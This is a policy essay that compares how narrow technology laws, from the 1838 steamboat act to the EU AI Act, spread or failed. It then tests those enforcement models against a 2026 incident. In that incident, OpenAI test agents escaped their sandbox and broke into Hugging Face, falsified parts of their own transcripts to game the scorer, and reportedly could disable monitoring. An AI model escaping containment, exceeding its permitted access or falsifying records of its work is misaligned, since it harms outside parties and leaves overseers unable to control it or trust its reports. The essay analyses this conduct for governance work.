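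Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act in the same 1998 spending bill as COPPA. The act required commercial websites to keep minors away from sexual material, for example by asking for a credit card. Unlike COPPA, it never took effect, because courts blocked it, and the government lost its last appeal in 2009. The act seemed to have no successors until 2022, when the first of many states passed a law requiring pornography sites to check ages. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in 2025. Judgments about whether a law has spread can therefore depend on when they are made.

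### The video rental law

Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988 after a reporter published the rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee (Gardner and Fee, 2026, *Supreme Court to Clarify Who Qualifies as a “Consumer”*). The Act bars a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing personally identifiable information about its customers (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of “Consumer” Under VPPA*). Customers can sue for $2,500 per violation plus attorneys' fees (JD Supra, *The Supreme Court Enters the Discussion*).

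An early version of the bill also covered library records, but its sponsors dropped that provision after failing to settle when the police could see the records. A few states passed similar laws, and Michigan's covers books and music too. Congress never extended the federal act to other records of what people read, hear or browse.

The video privacy law had a dramatic origin and bipartisan support, and it cost the government almost nothing because customers enforced it themselves. Its failure to spread may be partly due to how companies complied. A video shop only had to keep customers' rental records private, so it built no system that it could reuse for another law, and its customers never noticed the protection. By contrast, people learned about breach notification law from letters like ChoicePoint's.

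But the comparison is not entirely fair, because a federal law already applies in every state, while California's breach law left the other 49 states with a reason to pass their own. European countries with general data protection laws also had little need for a separate rule on videos.

The act has grown in a different way, through lawsuits, which can extend a statute to a new industry even if no legislature copies it. It covers cassettes and "similar audio visual materials", and lawyers now apply it to websites that show video. In *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, a man alleges that Paramount used a tracking tool on a sports website to disclose his viewing to Meta, according to Faegre Drinker's *From Blockbuster to Browser*. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide who counts as a "consumer" under the act, and was expected to hear the case in its 2026–27 term. The Washington Legal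 Foundation, a free-market legal group, objects in its *Salazar v. Paramount* (2026) that covering a subscriber to a free sports newsletter would make the act a serious restriction on targeted advertising.

### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt, raising the question of who might buy its database. Before a private company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, it must explain why in writing and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data and may not sell it. The act's most unusual part is its private right of action, which lets an injured person claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

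In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue over violations of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act without showing any further harm. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case over face recognition in photographs. In 2023 the same court held that a company could violate the act each time it scanned the same employee's finger. The restaurant chain White Castle said this could cost it more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature responded by limiting each person to one award of damages for repeated scans.

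Other states adopted the rules on notice and consent far more readily than the right of individuals to sue. Washington's 2017 biometric law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, as do most of the general state privacy laws that treat biometric data as sensitive. In New York City, however, customers can sue businesses that break the city's 2021 biometric rules.

Texas's biometric statute is older than Illinois's, although Texas is often listed among the states that copied Illinois. The two laws cover almost the same identifiers, but only the attorney general can enforce the Texas one. Illinois may therefore have borrowed from Texas and added private suits, which most other states did not adopt.

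A law that does not allow private suits can still lead to a very large penalty, but it may go unused for more than a decade. The Texas attorney general brought no case under the state's biometric statute until 2022, when he sued Meta. Two years later, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion.

### Section 230 and its few foreign copies

Section 230 grew out of two court rulings rather than an earlier narrow law. In the early 1990s one court protected CompuServe, which did not review what users posted. Another later held Prodigy responsible for a defamatory post, partly because it moderated its boards. Congress responded in 1996 with a rule that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else has posted. Courts soon applied this rule far beyond defamation. The main exceptions are federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

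Benkler saw a common pattern in the internet laws of the 1990s, in which Congress shielded providers from liability and gave them an enforcement role in exchange. This describes the DMCA well but Section 230 less well, because courts have not required providers to remove content to receive its main protection.

Few other countries adopted such broad protection. The United States put similar language into its 2018 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico and its 2019 digital trade agreement with Japan, but a side letter to the latter accepted Japan's existing law as sufficient. By then the EU had chosen immunity that depends on whether a provider knows about illegal content. Foreign governments seem to have been more willing to adopt immunity with conditions than without them, although America's unusually strong protection of speech would also explain the difference.

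### Europe's other ancestors

The EU borrowed COPPA's age limit, and probably the idea of breach notification, but it added them to a framework that came from earlier European law. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970 to govern the state's own computer files. Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. In 1981 a Council of Europe treaty set out general principles, including that organizations should collect data fairly, use them for a stated purpose, keep them accurate and secure, and let people see their own records. The EU's 1995 directive built on those principles, and the GDPR kept most of them.

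Hesse's law was also limited, but by who held the data rather than by the kind of harm. A legislature could extend it to private companies without inventing a new set of duties. The video rental law would have been much harder to extend because it covered little data other than what customers watched.

The EU's AI Act inherited most of its structure from product safety law. Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by setting broad safety requirements in law and leaving the technical details to standards bodies. A manufacturer checks its product against the requirements, sometimes with an outside assessor, and attaches the CE mark before selling it. National authorities can then remove dangerous products from the market. The European Commission's 2021 proposal applied the same sequence to "high-risk" AI systems. Legislators later added separate rules for general-purpose models, which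 have no single intended use to check.

These European laws count against the idea that general regulation usually grows out of a law on one harm. They don't count against path dependence, because Europe's legislators also started from what they had, which happened to include broader models.

### The steamboat law that failed

Congress regulated steamboats badly in 1838 and tried again in 1852. Boilers had been exploding since the 1810s, and in 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The government then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. In 1836 the institute gave Congress a draft bill with detailed rules on metal, thickness and pressure tests. Congress did not act until after more disasters, including the explosion of the *Moselle*, which killed about 150 people near Cincinnati in April 1838.

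The U.S. Congress' *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, passed that July, required steamboat owners to get a new license and to have their hulls inspected every year and their boilers every six months. A federal judge appointed inspectors when an owner applied, and the owner paid each of them five dollars. The inspector certified that the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act set no test for this. The fine for running without a license was $500, half of which went to the informer. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years in prison, and in a civil suit an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise.

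In *Administration and “The Democracy”* (2008), Mashaw explains why this failed. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Boats traveled through many districts, so a captain could choose the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for fees. Juries would not convict careless engineers of manslaughter. In the first decade prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine, and the penalties in six of those nine were reduced or canceled. Another rule required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made the boats so hard to handle that Congress withdrew the rule in 1843.

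In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers. Salaried inspectors tested every boiler each year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors heard appeals and met as a national board to write rules. Owners opposed parts of the act, though many in the West wanted a better inspection service. At the owners' urging, Congress removed the presumption of negligence.

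The law again followed deadly accidents. An encyclopedia entry, *Steamboat Act of 1852*, counts seven boiler explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act. That death toll may be too high. Estimates in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852, though they leave out other waters.

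The supervising inspectors' report gave 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. The earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors found. Even with the earlier number halved, deaths fell by more than half while traffic grew.

Langlois and colleagues tested the two acts with a regression on the explosion rate, meaning explosions per million miles traveled by passengers and crew. In simplified form:

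ln(explosion rate) = a + b × year + c × ln(age of fleet) + d × ln(crowding) + e × law

The variable "law" is 0 through 1852 and 1 afterward. Its coefficient was −1.049, which means the rate after the act was about 35 percent of what it would otherwise have been. A similar variable for the 1838 act was never statistically significant. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the break to 1848 or 1850, which supports the view that something changed around 1852.

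But steamboat travel had been getting safer for decades. The rate fell from 0.080 in 1825 to 0.006 in 1851, when federal law was absent or weak. Projecting that trend forward, Langlois and colleagues estimate that the rate in 1853 would have been 0.0095 without the act, while the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, and the actual rate was still 0.0022. The act seems to have brought forward improvements that would partly have come anyway. A better pump, which kept water in the boilers while a boat was docked, also spread shortly before 1852 and may account for some of the drop. The study is a first draft and has only eight years of data after the act.

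Of the laws here, the 1838 act comes closest to meeting the strict standard of Liebowitz and Margolis, because Congress had a better bill two years before it passed the act. It is less clear whether that bill could have passed, since Congress had resisted any regulation until the explosions of 1837 and 1838.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) compares the 1838 act with California's vetoed SB 1047 and attributes the earlier law's failure largely to vague standards that left the details for later. Mashaw's account suggests that who chose and paid the inspectors mattered at least as much. The 1852 act also gave inspectors wide discretion, but they no longer depended on the captain for their fee.

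The 1852 replacement also had weaknesses. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, with a badly patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed an estimated 1,700 or more people. In 1871 Congress strengthened central control of the inspectors and let them limit passenger numbers. In 1874 a Senate committee cited both the failed 1838 act and the 1852 act as evidence that Congress could regulate interstate transport, early in the process that led to the Interstate Commerce Commission.

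### Nine laws compared

The first three columns after the law's name cover the six parts of the enforcement model, in pairs.

| Law | Whom it binds; trigger | Duty; deadline | Enforcer; penalty | Copied | Dropped or changed | Time to major revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act (1838) | Owners; operating a steamboat | Inspect hull yearly, boilers every six months | Courts and informers; $500, civil liability, prison | Licensing and regular inspection | Fee-paid inspectors; presumption of negligence | 14 years |
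| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | Video providers; disclosure of customer data | Get consent before disclosure | Customers; $2,500 | Little, in a few states | Almost everything | 24 years, for online consent |
| EU data protection directive (1995) | Most organizations; use of personal data | Follow general principles throughout use | National authorities and courts; national penalties | Most principles, in the GDPR | General duty to register data use | 21 years |
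| Section 230 (1996) | Protects online services; suit over others' posts | None | Courts apply it as a defense; none | Wording in two trade agreements | Unconditional immunity, in most countries | 22 years, for sex trafficking |
| DMCA, section 512 (1998) | Services seeking protection; notice or knowledge | Remove "expeditiously" | Copyright owners; loss of immunity | Conditions of immunity; complaint form | Counter-notice, in many copies | None in the US; 22 years for the EU version |
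| COPPA (1998) | Child-directed services, or those that know a user is under 13 | Get parental consent before collecting data | FTC and states; civil penalties | Age 13; parental consent | Knowledge test, in later children's codes | 15 years for the rule; statute largely unchanged |
| California breach law (2002) | Agencies and businesses; exposure of unencrypted data | Notify victims "without unreasonable delay" | Injured customers; damages | Definition of a breach; encryption exemption | Victims as the only recipients; vague deadline | About 9 years for reports to the state; 23 for a fixed deadline |
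| Illinois biometric law (2008) | Private companies; collecting biometric data | Give notice and get a release first | Injured people; $1,000 or $5,000 | Notice and consent | Private suits, in most states | 16 years |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers and deployers; risk of the system or model | Assess before sale; report serious incidents within days | National authorities and Commission; up to 7 percent of turnover | Categories, in Colorado's 2024 act | Product-style assessment | Changes proposed after 15 months |

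### What helped laws spread

Cost to government explains little about which of these laws spread. The video and biometric laws needed hardly any public money, but neither spread in its original form. European data protection requires a staffed authority in each country, yet well over a hundred countries now have general laws of that kind.

Existing compliance systems are a better-supported explanation for why some laws spread. Through these systems, the DMCA's complaint form spread to trademark policies and COPPA's age limit spread to Europe. But companies build such systems mainly for laws that already matter to them, so the systems may be as much a result of a law's success as a cause of it.

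Industry opposition is a better predictor of which provisions get dropped than of whether a law spreads. Businesses fought letting individuals sue over biometrics, and most states left that right out of their laws. Colorado's duty of care was also dropped after businesses opposed it. But business groups fought California's breach notification law too, and similar laws still spread to every state. Concessions by the California law's sponsors may have helped. Another reason may be that a national company that has to notify Californians gains little by not notifying people elsewhere.

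An available enforcer probably affects whether a narrow law spreads, but American cases can't show how much because every state already has an attorney general. States differ in whether that office has the staff and interest to act.

Thierer (2020), in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, suggests a different reason why narrow American laws seldom grew into general ones. He argues that technology changed faster than legislatures could respond, so officials relied on guidance, voluntary codes and negotiated standards. This explanation fits federal privacy policy, where Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general law. It fits the states much less well, because they passed breach laws quickly and many have since passed general privacy laws.

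### What helped legislators escape

All three steamboat acts followed disasters, and so did the replacement of the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act. The 1906 act punished false labels but did not require companies to show that a medicine was safe. In 1938, a year after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred Americans, Congress required evidence of safety before sale. But many disasters produced no law. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York in 1824, a House bill failed because other business took priority.

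A disaster is not necessary either. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Its drafters had heavy steam engines in mind. Parliament freed light motor cars from these rules in 1896 because the rules were absurd for such vehicles and manufacturers wanted to sell them.

New regulators have a mixed record of updating the laws they enforce. They can revise only what the statute lets them revise, and must ask the legislature for any other change. The FTC kept COPPA usable by rewriting its rule, but could not change the statute's age limit. The steamboat board drafted 28 sections of amendments in 1856 and lobbied committees in both chambers, but Congress had not passed its proposals by 1860.

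Review clauses look even weaker, since the EU took 22 years to act on the one in the e-Commerce Directive. Legislators can borrow ideas from foreign laws quickly, as California did from Britain's design code, but a court blocked California's law.

Successful replacements more often had a usable draft already written. The 1852 act drew on the Franklin Institute's bill, the DSA on a 2018 recommendation, Colorado's 2026 law on a working group's proposal, and Adam's Law on an abandoned ballot measure. This pattern has its own selection problem, since unused drafts are easy to forget.

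### What nine laws cannot settle

The table's nine laws are too few to cover the 16 possible combinations of the four conditions for copying, each of which is either present or absent. The laws are also not independent of one another. For example, Congress passed the DMCA and COPPA in the same month, and European legislators borrowed from both.

Several explanations fit the same facts. States may have left private lawsuits out of their biometric laws because industry opposed them, because legislators saw the size of the claims in Illinois, or because attorneys general wanted to keep control of enforcement. The breach notification law may have spread further than the video privacy law because consumers could see it working, because it began in one state, or because people worried more about identity theft than about disclosure of their rental records.

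A researcher could choose cases more fairly by starting with all 62 measures on Benkler's list, discarding those that did not address a harm, and tracing the rest, including the obscure ones, through later statutes. This would still miss state laws, which matter because breach notification, the clearest case of copying, began as a state law.

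## Whether the inherited enforcement models fit frontier risks

A provision can spread because it is easy to copy, even to subjects it suits badly. Most of the provisions in this history were written for harms that happen often and that victims can discover. A photographer sees her picture on a stranger's blog, and a bank customer eventually notices a forged loan. Enforcers can therefore wait for a complaint, punish the company and expect other companies to be more careful.

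### What an enforcer would face

Waiting for harm before enforcing the law is dangerous with frontier risk because the worst harms may be irreversible. Fining a company does not contain a released pathogen, and nobody can retrieve a model's weights once strangers have copied them. The danger can also arise before a company sells anything, since developers train and test their most capable models internally. At that stage there may be no victim to complain. A person whose chance of dying in an AI-assisted attack has risen slightly has no way of knowing it. The evidence is on the developer's computers, so outsiders mostly learn what the company notices and chooses to disclose.

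Other features of frontier AI make enforcement easier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems, and that each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. An agency could assign staff to each of these companies, which the FTC could never do for the websites that COPPA covers. AI agents also write down much of their reasoning as they work, a kind of record that few human wrongdoers leave.

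The small number of developers may be temporary, though. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models OpenAI was testing that summer.

### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR investigated with help from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to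 have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The table combines OpenAI's account with its longer technical report and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use a message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the message board; they let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
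| July 5–7 | OpenAI repairs a compromised internal service and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff, though their leaders did not grasp what the message board meant |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which stops the intrusion itself |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not the source of the attack |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI investigates an alert, connects the attack to its test and announces its role | Everyone |

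The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI, however, writes that its own monitoring raised the alert on July 19 and that it then informed Hugging Face. In both accounts, the break-in had ended days before OpenAI discovered it.

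### Removal on complaint

A takedown rule works only if someone knows about the harm and knows where to send the complaint. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, but nobody connected it to OpenAI until July 20. Even a notice sent on July 13 would have arrived after the agents had taken passwords and downloaded private code.

Removal helps when a dangerous file is on a public site. Some of OpenAI's agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset limits how many people can get the data. Taking down a dangerous open-weight model also limits access, but only until people download it. The requirement to look for known identical copies, which Congress wrote for intimate images, does not cover copies on private computers.

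A government order to halt a model is the closest equivalent for frontier AI. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack. All three federal bills pending in December would let the government block a dangerous model. Officials could use this power before anyone is hurt, but they would need a source of information other than victims' complaints, and in June only people at OpenAI could have told them.

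### Consent

Under COPPA, a parent consents on behalf of a child who is using a website. But Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's test, and no consent form could have reached everyone whose computers an escaped agent might attack. More informative notices would not fix this, because the people who bear the risk are not parties to the transaction.

The law on computer intrusion depends on the owner's permission. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, it would probably have committed a federal crime. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agents to leave the test, and it is hard to establish criminal intent from a mistake about containment.

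A public agency could consent on everyone's behalf by approving a dangerous test before it starts. That would be a licensing system, which has its own drawbacks and little in common with a parent's online consent.

### Incident reporting

Reporting rules fit the problem of hidden evidence better than removal or consent rules, because they require the developer to share what only it can see. But California's SB 53 did not require a report in this case, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, also reports that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules.

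The exclusion is less clear than this coverage suggests. It applies to the clause on models that deceive their developer and covers only evaluations designed to provoke that deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking. METR found that agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small in scale. A regulator could call this deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, but it would also have to show that the falsification demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a company's lawyers could reasonably dispute its case.

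If SB 53 had covered any escape from a test environment, its effect would have depended on when the reporting duty began and how long the developer had to report. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, within two days of the later alert, so a duty starting with that alert would have added little. A duty starting with the June 27 alert could have mattered, but California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 12, after the attack had begun. The 72-hour deadline in New York's and Illinois's laws would have expired on June 30, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The agency would still have had to understand the report and act on it within those eleven days.

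It would also have depended on staff recognizing how serious their findings were. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders on June 27 correctly traced the activity to the evaluation and the message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. A trigger based on the company's own judgment of seriousness would probably have failed here, while one based on a fact, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, might have worked.

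Developers seem to have plenty of such facts to report. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing, but only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Nobody knows how many cases other developers have had.

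A broader trigger would create the same problem as COPPA, because a company that must report every escape it finds has a reason not to look very hard. A duty to report therefore needs a duty to monitor as well.

### Audit

An auditor can examine a company before anything goes wrong and doesn't need a victim, but the audit may come too late. The first entry on the agents' message board dates from May 12, and the break-in began 60 days later. A yearly audit would most likely have fallen outside those 60 days.

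An audit might still have found older weaknesses. Many agents shared one set of credentials for an internal service, which let them leave each other notes. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also states that its public products' guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A competent auditor could have asked why the company's most dangerous tests ran without them, but might not have thought to in early 2026, because the question seems obvious mainly in hindsight.

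METR's investigation gives some idea of what a serious audit would involve. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the limits of the review, excluding the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own systems and its plans for fixing the problems. It could also redact any non-public information, though METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, and OpenAI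 twice invited them back and gave them more data. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not depend on developers' invitations.

### Penalties for broken promises

SB 53 fines companies for breaking the safety frameworks they publish. This approach suits a subject where legislators do not know what to require. Its weakness is that courts will have to interpret wording the companies wrote.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Companies can also promise less, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to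 pause development near certain danger points.

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in under older, more general law. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, under a statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. It says the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

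The deception claim resembles the FTC's privacy cases. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted only 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every user who was misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations.

The nuisance claim fits frontier risk better. It concerns rights that a whole community shares, so the state does not need an individual victim. A judge can also order the company to change its conduct before the next incident. But OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a public right, and a judge who rules for the state would have to supervise technical safety measures without an expert agency's help.

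Timing is again a problem, because the states were all asking about events that had ended in July. A group of states wrote to OpenAI demanding information, and Alabama's attorney general then issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. The California suit also draws on OpenAI's own later disclosures about agents that could disable monitoring. Other companies may conclude that what they disclose will be used against them. CIRCIA, the federal cyber incident law, protects companies' reports from such use.

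### Starting with a narrow law

People who favor narrow first steps can point to OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but, in the month after the break-in, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Because SB 53 existed, there was a text to amend, an office to receive reports and a specific gap to complain about. Without it, the debate would have started with whether to regulate at all.

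OpenAI's request could also benefit it commercially. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the extra costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI made much the same argument a year earlier, when it opposed state rules. Kimura thinks the protections may be necessary anyway. Limiting the duty to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold would address most of the objection for now.

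Critics of narrow laws worry that a weak statute uses up the attention that a strong one would need. Legislators can tell voters they have dealt with AI, while companies organize their compliance around the weak duty and then defend it. The evidence on attention is against the critics so far, since Congress had three stronger bills before it within five months of the incident. But those bills may have depended on the incident, and a worse one could have done serious harm before stronger bills reached Congress.

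The argument about weak duties is stronger. New York and Illinois largely copied California's definition of an incident, so all three states' laws fail to cover escapes that hurt nobody. This is harder to fix than a mistake in one statute because three legislatures would have to act, and a company that operates nationally has little reason to ask for all three corrections.

### Rules that fix a mistaken assumption

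A strict law can also cover the wrong things. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to control home taping. The act required digital recorders to include copy controls, but people soon began copying music on personal computers, which it did not cover. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover an early portable MP3 player either.

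Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier laws that depend on training compute will become outdated in the same way. Their example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. O1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because it used more computing power to answer each question. SB 1047's threshold almost certainly would not have covered it.

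Even counting the operations is difficult. A company may use one model to write training data for another, and a legislature would have to decide whether that work counts. It would also need rules for runs that fail and restart, and for models that keep learning after release. If a covered model finds a way to train its successor with far fewer operations, the law may not cover the successor. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could plan their training to stay just below the threshold.

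### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. The law might cover a company based on its annual spending on AI research or computing. The company's duties could then cover everything it does that creates the risk, including how it protects research secrets and guards against sabotage by employees. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on particular uses work less well because they burden every business that adopts AI and may miss dangers specific to frontier AI.

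The Hugging Face incident supports them. The model that led the attack was for internal research only, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered it. More than one model took part, and hundreds of agents together achieved what none could have done alone, which measuring a single model would not have revealed. The failures were in how one company built its test environment, read its alerts and decided when to stop.

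But a company trigger determines only which companies are covered, and the paper deliberately leaves their duties open. A law that combined a spending threshold with SB 53's definition of an incident would still not have required a report in July. The trigger could also miss a small company that cheaply copies a large one's methods, a danger Newsom raised in his veto. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on models and uses have some role, and a sensible law might keep a capability test for developers below the spending threshold. Their case has grown stronger since they wrote, because Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

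### Private regulators under public license

In a 2023 paper, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the license of any that failed.

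Private regulation is attractive because private regulators could hire experts at salaries that agencies cannot pay, and could change their methods without waiting for a legislature. A regulator that used poor methods would lose customers or its license, whereas a poor statute might last for decades.

Owners paid the steamboat inspectors of 1838, and captains could choose the most lenient. Private regulators paid by the companies they oversee could face the same pressure to be lenient. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise these regulators and have the power to expel lax ones. This works if the government can measure the outcome. For self-driving cars, officials can compare regulators by the number of crashes. But they cannot compare regulators by catastrophes, which are supposed never to happen, because a careless regulator could go years without one. They would have to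 count something else, such as escapes from test environments, and would again face the problem of getting companies to find and report them. A market with five to ten customers might also support only two or three regulators, each afraid of losing its largest client.

### Building the power to act later

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hold off on rules for now and prepare to regulate well. They want agencies to hire experts, set up secure testing and information-sharing, and obtain flexible legal powers, all of which takes years. They accept that statutes are "stickier" than people expect, so a bad early rule may be hard to undo. Because AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, they argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation.

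The point about lead times is persuasive. In the Hugging Face case, an agency without staff who could read the June alert could not have acted on it, however strong its powers. The argument for unlimited spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock reason that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify a program's cost, given the stakes. Advocates of strict safety rules could use the same reasoning to justify serious harm to innovation, which Winter and Bullock reject.

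The essay's strategy also requires someone to decide when preparation is no longer enough. The essay appeared in April 2026, three months before the break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot" but others could see as a contained accident. A government with excellent capacity can still put off using it, especially if the companies it would restrain are important to the economy. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger action would help, though it would mean writing some of the early rules the strategy is meant to avoid.

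### Keeping a law changeable

Whatever kind of law a legislature starts with, it can reduce the risk of lock-in by including a way to revise it. The easiest way is to set a review date, but the EU waited a long time to change its e-Commerce Directive despite the review clause, which suggests that requiring a review achieves little. An expiry date is stronger because the legislature has to vote to keep the law. However, it also lets opponents end a good law by doing nothing, and companies may put off expensive safety work if they expect the duty to lapse. Even a yearly review would be slow compared with an incident that developed in two months.

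A law can adapt faster if an agency can update its definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine a large developer by regulation. The later version that the California State Assembly analyzed gave state officials only an advisory role. Giving an agency the power to change the definition makes the law somewhat less predictable for companies and moves lobbying from the legislature to the agency. A future administration could also use the power to narrow the law. Legislators can limit this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by setting a minimum scope for the law.

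Information powers let officials demand records, interview staff and inspect systems before they know which rule they need. SB 53 makes a small start by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A fuller power might cover the questions that, according to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to answer, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The main expense is expert staff. An agency that holds the details of frontier models also becomes a target for spies, and employees who expect officials to read their messages may write less down.

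Licensing or prior approval is the only one of these remedies that can stop a dangerous activity without relying on the company to report it first. It is also the most burdensome, since officials would delay harmless projects as well as dangerous ones, and established companies could afford the process more easily than new ones. Licensing can create its own lock-in, because companies that have paid for a license will defend the system that keeps competitors out.

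When approval is required matters as much as how strict it is. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the July attack, so an agency that approved only public releases would not have reviewed it. If approval had been required before internal testing, an official could have asked about the test environment, but would have needed to know more about its weaknesses than OpenAI's own security staff did. Licensing the whole company, with inspections and a power to suspend testing, would avoid a separate decision on every model, but it would still have needed an inspector who knew about the June alert and was willing to stop the run.
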